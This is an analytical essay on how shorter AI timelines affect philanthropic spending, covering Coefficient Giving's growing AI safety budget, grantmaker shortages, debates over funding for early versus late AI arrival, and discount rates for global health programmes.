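Another reader of Dickens's essay thought that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set its spending rate by how many good projects it could find, regardless of its timelines. Timelines clearly affect its spending rate today. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave these totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and creating organisations).

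| Year | Money committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The head of this work at Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI sooner, potentially within a few years. This change is based on rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. Many experts have also moved their dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues use largely the same evidence, so other forecasters should not count Coefficient Giving's change of view as further evidence.

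Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described a similar change in her own thinking. She was slow to feel the urgency of AI safety, and changed her mind because evidence of progress accumulated and she trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

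Coefficient Giving has a second reason to spend faster, which would apply even if its timelines had not changed. It expects other donors to bring much more money into the field and wants organisations to be ready to use it. Hiring and planning take time, so money today helps them prepare more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if AI arrives late. The sixfold rise in two years therefore can't show how strongly a funder should respond to shorter timelines alone.

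A budget of $1 billion doesn't by itself show what rate of spending Coefficient Giving has chosen, because it is 10% of a $10 billion fund but 25% of a $4 billion one. Tuna says that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their fortune.

### Bigger grants and faster decisions

Last year Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The team is called Short Timelines Special Projects and also carries out new initiatives, according to *Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving's profile of the team's leader. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their work across early and late arrival dates.

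Coefficient Giving's grants have grown too, and most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute.

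Making grants faster gives grantees more time to work and lets each grantmaker handle more grants. These are better reasons for speed than the risk that AI will arrive during an investigation, which is a fairly weak one. With a median wait of five years, a three-month delay carries about a 3% chance that AI comes before the grant starts. Considering only that risk, three more months of checking would be worthwhile if it improved the grant by more than 3%.

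### A shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. In May, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves that money unspent for another year.

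A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder, found this hard to believe. The commenter could name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, and SFF manages to make such grants with temporary staff. Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations lack money because they want other funders, so that they depend less on Coefficient Giving. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet its funding bar. Others are waiting for someone to study their plans, and more grantmakers would help only this last group. Muehlhauser expected most of the new staff's time to go into planning and finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

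SFF's latest main round partly supports the commenter's view. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), twelve part-time recommenders proposed $63 million in grants, more than twice the upper end of SFF's estimate. But the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion and delays, and some applications that evaluators had recommended received no money. A fund can give much more with few permanent staff, though it may make more mistakes.

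Coefficient Giving is adding people, but its budget has grown faster than its staff. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted about 30 grant staff who seemed to focus on AI safety, and the November edition counted 43 on AI teams. A $1 billion annual budget works out to about $23 million for each of those 43 people, which makes Muehlhauser's estimate for a new hire plausible.

### Can organisations use the money?

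Announced grants overstate how fast organisations are spending, because many cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years, or about $23 million a year. Manifund cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million across all its programmes but had paid out only about $200 million. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending turns into research at once, so comparisons between their rates and a real budget should count money when the grantee spends it.

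AI safety has plenty of beginners, but experienced researchers who can supervise them are much harder to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000–2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026. Many programmes also take fewer people than they have room for. A grant can't produce experienced supervisors within a year, so a funder with short timelines could pay experienced people to move from other work. A funder who expects AI in 2040 has time to train new supervisors.

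Some organisations are nevertheless growing very quickly. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, went from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Nobody can yet tell whether they will maintain the quality of their work.

Small projects could use more money, but they could absorb only a small share of what is available. A $1 million round on the platform grantmaking.ai drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, of which 33 received money. Funding the other 58 at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. To spend hundreds of millions well, funders need large organisations, and many of those don't exist yet. Coefficient Giving is trying to create them through Project Tailwind, which looks for founders and offers them up to $200 million or more.

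### Dependence on one funder and on AI wealth

In July, Lewars (2026) doubted in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that any large funder could more than double its giving each year. Coefficient Giving as a whole is close to that limit. Its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $2 billion in 2026, up from over $1 billion. Its AI safety giving has grown faster, to nearly three times last year's level. The added money has not come from global health, for which Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also announced a large increase.

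Lewars argues that a second funder of the same size would be better than a larger Coefficient Giving. One grantmaker's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think. Shorter timelines strengthen the argument, since an organisation that loses its main funder may not have time to find another. Lewars advises wealthy donors and so has an interest in money going elsewhere, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Lewars concedes that new funders would compete for the same scarce grantmakers, and that having more funders who can act alone gives a harmful project more chances of finding support.

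Manifund's rough figures show that other funders are growing as well.

| Funder | Given to AI safety, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million | 12 |
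| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 |

The $409 million is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 because Manifund added up everything in two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, which cover a different range of work. Five smaller funders bring the expected total for 2026 to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 70% to just over half, though the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain because the foundation has not published a list of its AI grants.

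Much of the new money depends on the success of AI companies. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) warns that if their shares fall, budgets for checking AI will shrink just as checking becomes more important. A serious accident could cause this by lowering share prices while showing that AI was dangerous. If shares fell because progress had slowed, there would be more time to prepare, so the spending would be less urgent.

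Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't link investment returns to when AI arrives, but AI shares may gain most when AI is on course to arrive early. A funder who holds them would then have more money when timelines are short. That money helps only if the funder can sell the shares and find people to use it in time. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to grow in the hope of such money. Those that hire before it arrives might have to make cuts if share prices fall, so a funder who wants them to expand quickly should commit several years of support in advance.

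## Whether safety money should target early or late arrival

After deciding how fast to spend, a funder still has to choose which arrival dates each grant should prepare for. The value of preparing for a date is its probability multiplied by leverage, the good a grant does if AI arrives then, so the most probable date is not always the best one to prepare for. Suppose a funder gives AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance of arriving in the 2030s, but thinks a grant would do three times as much good in the early case. Preparing for early arrival is then worth 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, compared with 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, for the 2030s, so the funder should prepare for early arrival first.

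Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to leverage. The arguments about leverage are also much less precise.

### The case for early dates

If AI arrives within two or three years, almost nobody except the people now working on safety will have prepared for it, so each of them will have more influence. By 2040, governments, companies and other donors will have had time to join in. But a contributor to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, an online discussion among people reconsidering their priorities, suggested that very late arrival could also be neglected, because a long lull in AI progress might discredit the field and drive people out of it.

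Plans for early arrival can also be more specific, because a funder can name the companies likely to build the technology, the methods they will probably use and the officials who will be in office. LintzA (2025) made this argument in *The Game Board has been Flipped* in January 2025 and advised people to heavily discount any plan that needs several years. But even near-term plans can go out of date quickly. LintzA also thought that events of the previous few months, including Donald Trump's election and the release of a cheap and capable Chinese model, had already made many strategies for governing AI obsolete.

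Preparing for early arrival also leaves funders more room to change course. A funder who prepares for 2028 can switch to later dates in 2029 if AGI has not arrived, but one who prepared only for 2040 cannot go back and prepare if it arrives in 2028. For this reason LintzA thought that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could justify making early arrival a top priority.

The last argument is that early arrival is more dangerous. In the earlier three-window example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI arrives by 2030, 10% if it arrives in the second window, and 5% in the third. The first window starts with a fifth of the probability of arrival but two-fifths of the total risk. The median arrival date is 2038, but if a catastrophe happens, its median date is about 2033. Someone who cares mostly about preventing catastrophe has a reason to plan for the earlier date.

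However, higher risk does not always mean higher leverage. In the S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer used, a little extra preparation raises the chance of success, Q, by an amount proportional to Q × (1 − Q). That product is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and small when either is almost certain. The table applies this formula to three invented views.

| Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Leverage of early work relative to late work |
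|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 4.4 times |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 30% | 0.2 times |

Early arrival is more dangerous on all three views, but the most pessimistic one favours late dates by more than four to one. This is because someone who thinks early arrival is nearly hopeless should work on the cases where there is still a chance. Delaney lists both arguments, finds the case for early dates a bit stronger, and suggests that people plan for roughly the 30th percentile of their timelines. That is about 2029 on the curve Kokotajlo gave in March and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's, so people who accept Delaney's rule can still prepare for quite different dates.

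### Forethought's three scenarios

The most detailed reply to the case for early dates is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill. They compare three dates for fully automated AI research and development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who probably leads | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, possibly a new company or a government project; China has a substantial chance | The US and China are about equally likely |
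| The world at the time | Much like today, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI | A decade of experience with AI at least as good as today's | AI is deeply embedded in the economy |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast and driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| The safety field | Fairly rich, but unable to spend most of its money well in time | Larger, with more ways to use money | Two more decades of learning and saving, but perhaps few good grants left |

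Taylor and MacAskill accept that early dates are more neglected and probably more dangerous, but reply that money, staff and knowledge all grow with time. They put past growth in the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would multiply by about two to six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. Useful work would grow by less, because returns diminish. With the exponent of 0.3 from the spending models, spending six times as much in a year produces only about 1.7 times as much work.

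Later arrival may also give funders a better way to spend money. If progress after automation is slow, there could be a long period in which AI can do a researcher's job and people can still control it. A funder could then pay for thousands of AI systems to do safety research at once, without the recruitment and training that limit the field today. But if AI arrives later, other people will also have more money and knowledge by then, and more of them will be working on the problem, so the most valuable projects may already have funding.

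Taylor and MacAskill's main addition is to ask what a prevented takeover is worth. A grant that stops AI from seizing power achieves less if a small group of people then seizes it instead, or if a war or pandemic wrecks civilisation. The value of reducing takeover risk is therefore

reduction in the risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

They think the second term is highest for arrival around 2035. Institutions would have more warning than if it arrived in 2027, and progress would probably be slower, making it harder for one company or government to pull far ahead. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead, and they put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China leads. The world would also have been exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power conflict for longer before superintelligence could help prevent them.

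### The break-even calculation

To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated the chance that the world would pass each of four tests, assuming that AI does not take over and that the world has passed the earlier ones. They count the future as valuable only if the world passes all four, so multiplying the four chances gives the future's value on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

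| Test | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with influence have good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People's values survive reflection, and groups with different values cooperate | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
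| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

MacAskill's products are much lower, partly because he gives some weight to a narrow view of which values are good enough. That hardly matters for choosing which arrival date to target, since only the ratios between the products for different dates count. On Taylor's figures, the future is worth about 1.3 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 (0.27 / 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is worth about 1.5 times as much.

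Suppose the two dates are equally probable, and an actor could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035. Given these ratios, the actor should prefer to target the 2027 case only if they could cut risk there by more than about 1.3 points, on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 points, on MacAskill's. If 2035 is twice as probable, the required cut doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

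The note's published figures imply that the future is worth 55–90% more in 2035 than in 2045. The upper end uses 0.14 as the product of Taylor's 2045 estimates, but the correct product is 0.157. Correcting this narrows the range to roughly 60–75%, still in favor of 2035.

More importantly, almost all of 2035's 30–50% advantage over 2027 comes from the last two tests, on values and reflection. If a funder uses only the tests on concentration of power and other catastrophes, 2035 is ahead by just 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls the estimates for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. They also say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest on a different day. Their argument that a funder should consider the value of the future is sound, but the 30–50% figure is too uncertain to decide a close case.

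### Why researchers and funders get different answers

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet the break-even condition. They already know the problems, and many work at or with the companies that would build AI if it arrived by 2027. By 2035 a government project or a Chinese company might lead instead, and these people would have much less influence over it. Their skills are also the ones the field lacks most when time is short.

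Money is harder to use quickly because experienced supervisors are scarce, and Taylor and MacAskill doubt that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. A grant made now to train people, or to build an organisation that trains them, could do much more by 2035. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise researchers who can do direct work now to focus on early arrival, and funders to focus on arrival nearer 2035.

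This argument applies much more to the largest funders than to small ones. Total AI safety giving in 2026 is well below tens of billions, and a small donor can still find good unfunded projects, like those on grantmaking.ai, without waiting until 2035. Money that pays an experienced researcher to leave other work also has the same leverage as that researcher's labor.

Preparing for AI that arrives in 2035 can also require spending well before then. A new doctoral programme, for example, needs money now because its graduates will take years to become useful. A funder can therefore follow the previous section's case for spending faster and still direct much of the money towards later arrival dates.

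For work on problems other than AI takeover, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend targeting AI arrival around 2045. This work is useful only if AI does not take over, which they think is more likely if it arrives later. But Taylor also estimates that, if the US leads, the risk of a coup falls from about 22% for arrival in 2027 to 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. LintzA lists preventing power grabs among the things to work on now. Grants to prevent coups may therefore have the most leverage when they target early arrival, even if work on society's longer-term values should target a later one.

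### Ord's portfolio

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues against choosing a single date. He says the lasting disagreement between well-informed people justifies a distribution about as broad as his own, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. A forecaster who gives a narrow range assumes that nearly everyone who disagrees has misread the evidence, even though many of them know things the forecaster cannot judge well.

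A broad distribution over arrival dates does not let people plan for whichever date suits them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others think it could take ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which it can finish only if the eruption comes later. He thinks governments give too little attention to early arrival, while people who work on AI safety may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it.

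A slow project can be worth funding even if AI may arrive before it finishes. Ord says a five-year project may lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value for this reason, but that the loss hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Another is AI governance, an idea he had to ask about ten years ago and now a field with hundreds of practitioners.

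These examples are successes picked in hindsight, and a funder choosing projects today cannot know which ones will grow like that. For typical cases, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. This guess is more modest than the examples suggest, since if most slow projects did ten times as much good as the alternatives, nearly all of them would remain the best option after a 50% discount. The discount depends on the forecast. Someone who gives AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years should fund a project that takes five years to produce benefits only if it would do more than five times as much good as one with immediate benefits.

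One critic agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should focus on early arrival. The critic put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The critic thought work aimed at early arrival has more leverage, partly because concrete problems help people think clearly, and that most of it will still be useful if AI comes later. The critic also thought that work designed for late arrival usually helps less if AI comes early.

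The choice between grants can depend on how much value work designed for early arrival keeps if AI comes late. Suppose a grant designed for early arrival does 2 units of good if AI comes early and f units if it comes late, while a grant designed for late arrival does nothing in the early case and 1 unit in the late case. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the early grant has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.8f and the late grant 0.8, so the early grant is better if f is above 0.5. With a 50% chance, the early grant is better even if f is zero. The critic and Ord could therefore agree about leverage and still choose different grants, because they give early arrival different probabilities.

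Another reader doubted that the AI safety community had hedged well against early arrival. This reader thought the community does too much alignment research and too little to slow AI down, and that much of its research on other problems implicitly assumes there will be years to use the results. If so, the number of people who talk about early arrival is a poor guide to how much of their work would help if AI did arrive early. A third reader pointed out that urgency can do harm, since AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify racing ahead. That is a reason to check what a project planned for early arrival would do if AI arrives later, especially if the project would speed up AI development.

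Some of the work that would help if AI arrives late can't be put off. Movements grow by recruiting people who recruit others, and some international agreements have to be reached step by step, so no amount of money could make up for waiting until 2034 to start. Some people suggest a simpler rule: do the work suited to early arrival now and leave the work suited to late arrival until later. That is sensible for work that can be postponed with little loss.

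### Matching grants to dates

Some grants produce results sooner than others, so a funder can target early or late AI arrival partly by choosing what to fund. The table draws on suggestions from Taylor and MacAskill, Delaney, LintzA and Ord.

| Type of grant | Arrival dates it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques | Early | Developers could use them at once |
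| Policy and governance work inside AI companies | Early | These companies would build the technology |
| Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | Early | They can influence the public and officials within months |
| US government policy | Any | The US matters in all three scenarios, though the officials will change |
| Safety research and policy in China | Middle or late | It takes years to build, and China is more likely to lead later |
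| Programmes for school and university students | Middle or late | Students need years to gain skills and influence |
| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | Middle or late | They may later reach more powerful posts |
| New research fields and alternatives to current alignment methods | Late | They depend on many steps and may fail for years before they succeed |

The categories are rough, since Ord counts founding an organisation as slow work, but Coefficient Giving has moved towards finding founders because its timelines have become shorter. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving had received no good applications to fill some important gaps, and closed an open call for proposals so that staff could work on filling them. A new organisation suits early arrival if experienced people can start work within months, but one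 that must first train its own staff is better suited to late arrival.

Which arrival dates a grant should target also depends on the people it supports. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May, Todd considered scenarios from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. Delaney would have staff at leading AI companies concentrate on very early dates and school students on late ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. Ord likewise wants people to specialise while the community covers every plausible date. A large funder can divide the dates among its teams, as Coefficient Giving does with one team for early arrival and others that hedge. A small funder can instead fill a gap left by other funders.

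That gap is hard to find because, as Delaney notes, nobody seems to have worked out how much current effort goes towards each date. Large funders could work this out with fairly little effort by recording, for every grant, when they expect it to have most of its effect and how much good it would still do if AI came five years earlier or later. The totals would show whether Ord is right that early arrival already gets more effort than a hedge would require.

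### What evidence could settle

The most useful evidence would compare how much funders can reduce risk at short notice with how much the same resources reduce it over many years. The sharp rise in grants in 2026 offers a partial test. If the organisations that received them have experienced staff at work by the end of 2027, and AI companies are using methods they developed, then funders can do more about early arrival than Taylor and MacAskill assume. If most of the money is still unspent or paying for recruitment, Taylor and MacAskill's advice to funders will look right. Funders could also judge whether quick or slow grants from the early 2020s contributed more to the methods and policies now in use.

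Such a test would settle the question only if the result strongly favored one side. Nobody can observe how many percentage points of takeover risk a grant removed, so a funder could not tell a ratio of 1.3 from one of 1.5. They might be able to tell 0.2 from 4, roughly the range that different views of the danger produced in the S-curve example. Disagreement about how much extra work reduces the risk therefore matters more than disagreement about the value of the future, where Taylor's and MacAskill's ratios for 2035 and 2027 are close.

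That value would remain a matter of judgement whatever the grants achieved. No result before transformative AI arrives could show whether people will have better values in 2035 than in 2027, or whether a future shaped by China would be worse than one shaped by the US. Some of the probabilities will become clear with time. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, nobody will need to prepare for that scenario. But a funder will then face the same choice between preparing for arrival in 2029 and in 2037, with little more evidence about which scenario offers more leverage.

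## What shorter timelines mean for global health and animal welfare

Many funders of AI safety also pay for bed nets, vaccines and campaigns for farm animals. If they start to expect transformative AI sooner, they can move money from these causes to AI safety, leave the budgets unchanged, or keep funding the same causes but change which projects they support and how fast they spend.

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025) argues for changing the work within each cause. Häberli expects AI to reshape the world within 10–15 years and thinks people working on causes other than AI mostly act as if it won't. One of his examples is teaching. In Ghana, a trial with 637 students tested an AI mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, though a quarter of the students dropped out. After eight months, students who used the tutor had gained 5.1 points on a 35-question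 test, compared with 2.1 for the rest. An education funder could act on results like these without funding AI safety.

### Worldviews and marginal returns

The usual rule for dividing a budget is to equalise marginal returns. If the last dollar spent on bed nets does more good than the last dollar spent on vaccine research, the funder should move money from research to nets. The return on nets falls as the best opportunities are funded, and the funder stops moving money when the last dollar does equal good in both.

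The rule works within global health. Coefficient Giving uses it to decide how much to give to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for cost-effective programmes in poor countries. But the two organisations measure cost-effectiveness in different units, so Coefficient Giving has to convert between them. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) raised the value of a GiveWell unit by 44%. Most of the change came from a comparison in which each organisation's researchers assessed a sample of the other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did.

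An exchange rate between bed nets and AI safety, or between helping children and helping chickens, is much harder to set because it depends on ethical views that no trial can test. One response is worldview diversification, in which the funder sets aside a substantial budget for each set of ethical and factual assumptions it finds plausible, even if funding based on one set has a much higher expected value.

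Splitting money between worldviews can conflict sharply with equalising returns. Suppose a funder thinks a dollar of AI safety work has a 10% chance of doing 100 times as much good as a dollar of health work, and a 90% chance of doing none. The expected value of the safety dollar is then 10 times that of the health dollar. If returns diminish so that each cause should receive money in proportion to its value, health gets 9% of the budget, and less than 5% if news about AI doubles the value of safety work. A funder who gives each worldview half the money would give health 50% in both cases.

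A fixed split protects global health funding if the 10% or the 100 is wrong, and both are guesses, but it also keeps funding from responding to real news. The best compromise is probably to equalise returns among grants that share a worldview and change the split between worldviews only occasionally. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how far diversification should go. Alexander Berger sees a modest benefit in funding GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants alongside riskier ones, while Otis Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that benefit.

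### Discounting slow benefits

Within global health, timelines matter most for programmes whose benefits take decades to arrive. Deworming is the standard example. GiveWell expects it to help mainly by raising the treated children's earnings when they grow up, and transformative AI might change the economy before then.

GiveWell (2020) uses a discount rate to compare future gains in income with gains today. The rate is 4% a year, made up of 1.7 points for rising incomes, 0.9 for benefits that compound over time, and 1.4 for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe or other upheaval prevents the expected benefits. At a discount rate r, a benefit of B a year that starts after a years and lasts for n years is worth

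B × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / (r × (1 + r)^a)

If deworming raises earnings for 40 years, starting eight years after treatment, increasing the discount rate r from 4% to 5% cuts the value of deworming by 20%, and increasing r to 7% cuts it by 46%. A 2022 critique of GiveWell found similar reductions of 19% and about 45% using GiveWell's own model.

The critic chose these rates by turning AI timelines into a yearly probability. If AI has a constant chance x of arriving each year and a median wait of T years, then

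x = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

Cotra's median at the time, 2040, was 18 years away, which gives a rate of 3.8% a year. A survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2059, or 1.9% a year. After allowing for other dangers, the critic put the total rates at about 7% and 5% respectively. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, which gives 5.6% a year and a total of 8–10%, depending on how much of GiveWell's 1.4 percentage points already covers AI.

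Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, calculated what rates of 5% and 10% would do to several programmes.

| Programme | Change at 5% | Change at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (four charities) | −17% to −19% | −64% to −68% |
| Bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | −5% | −14% |
| Cash transfers (GiveDirectly) | −2% | −11% |
| Malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium) | −3% | −9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Joshi measured some programmes relative to cash transfers, which also lose value. But deworming clearly loses far more value than the other programmes.

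A single high discount rate exaggerates the loss when the forecaster is unsure about timelines. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* recommends using a probability distribution over rates instead. In the example above, the stream of earnings is worth 23% more if the rate has an even chance of being 4% or 10% than if it is fixed at 7%, because most of the expected value comes from the case where AI arrives late. Ord gives a 10% chance that AI is more than a century away, so a constant rate of 5.6% a year is too high for anyone who shares his view.

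### What GiveWell does now

Most of GiveWell's leading programmes depend much less on long-term income gains than deworming does. In December 2025, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* put these gains at 20–30% of the benefits of its four top charities. If AI made them worthless, the top charities would lose at most about 30% of their value.

Kokotajlo asked GiveWell how its recommendations would change at a discount rate of about 10%. GiveWell replied that it didn't expect its list of top charities to change, but that deworming would look less cost-effective.

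GiveWell later commissioned Rethink Priorities to review the rate. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended only a small increase, to 4.3%, mostly because Rethink Priorities expected incomes to grow faster. The recommended rate still included 1.4 points for temporal uncertainty, which Rethink Priorities considered roughly in line with other organisations' estimates. The review dates from 2023, before many forecasters shortened their AI timelines.

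The 4% rate also discounts future benefits more heavily than a comparison with the World Bank's 10–12% suggests, because GiveWell applies it to percentage gains in income, not to sums of money. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, point out that 4% on percentage gains equals more than 7% on fixed sums. As people grow richer by about 3% a year, the same extra $100 becomes a smaller percentage of their income. A funder with Ord's timelines should still recalculate the value of deworming, but has little reason to reorder GiveWell's top charities.

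### Lives saved before AI arrives

The case for steeper discounting is weakest for programmes that save lives. GiveWell applies its full 4% discount rate to income, while Rethink Priorities recommended discounting health benefits only for temporal uncertainty. A bed net can prevent a child's death within a year or two, and transformative AI is unlikely to save that child first.

An AI catastrophe would still cut that child's life short. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* suggests treating this risk as an extra discount, so that a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years adds about one percentage point to the annual discount rate. But one reader of the 2022 critique pointed out that a life saved might be worth more if AI goes well, because the child could live longer and in better conditions.

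For example, a child might normally live another 60 years. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years reduces this to an expected 55. If there is also a 40% chance that AI medicine extends the child's remaining life to 80 years, the expected total is 63 (0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 80). These numbers are invented, and a pessimist about alignment would get a lower answer, but shorter timelines can raise the value of saving a life.

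The same reader thought AI might take years to reach the poorest countries, so health programmes would remain useful after it arrived. The critic conceded this weakened the argument for a higher rate, though another reader doubted the delay would be long enough to matter much. These replies do less to support income programmes. An extra dollar will matter less to poor families if AI makes them much richer, but a child who has died of malaria can't benefit from AI at all. So shorter timelines favour saving lives over raising future incomes.

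### Fast and slow interventions

In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Cook distinguishes more broadly between fast and slow interventions. A fast intervention does all its good almost at once, such as giving someone pain relief or paying people to eat fewer animal products for a while. A slow intervention keeps working for years, such as improving a child's education or passing an animal welfare law. Cook thinks most of the best known options in global health and animal welfare are slow, and assumes their benefits stop when AGI arrives because everybody is then either rich or dead.

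In one of Cook's examples, the best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run. In a simple version, the fast intervention produces 5 units of good. The slow one starts at 1 unit a year and fades by 5% a year, which adds up to 20. If AI has a yearly chance h of arriving, the slow intervention's expected total falls to 1 / (0.05 + h).

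| Median wait for AI | Good done by slow intervention | Good done by fast intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 5 |
| 20 years | 11.8 | 5 |
| 10 years | 8.4 | 5 |
| 5 years | 5.3 | 5 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 5 |

The slow intervention remains the better choice until the median wait drops below about four and a half years. Someone with Ord's dates should keep funding the best slow work here, while someone with Kokotajlo's should switch. Cook's fuller model also includes diminishing returns, so a funder buys some of each and shifts gradually. It allows for a possible year's warning before AGI, during which a funder would spend everything on fast interventions, and Cook suggests preparing for that. He built the model for illustration and only weakly endorses these conclusions.

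Some slow projects become more valuable if AI is near. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) describes a future in which AI discovers treatments quickly but clinical trials, regulators and distribution can't keep up. Trial sites in poor countries take years to build and would be most useful after AI had sped up discovery, which is the opposite of Cook's assumption. In June, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for preparing global health for advanced AI. It offered grants of up to $10 million, usually for two years, for work such as mapping bottlenecks in drug development or planning an institution to bring AI's benefits to the global poor.

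### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. On 23 July, in partnership with Good Ventures, it raised this to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the new commitment nearly doubles the total Coefficient Giving had committed to them over the past decade.

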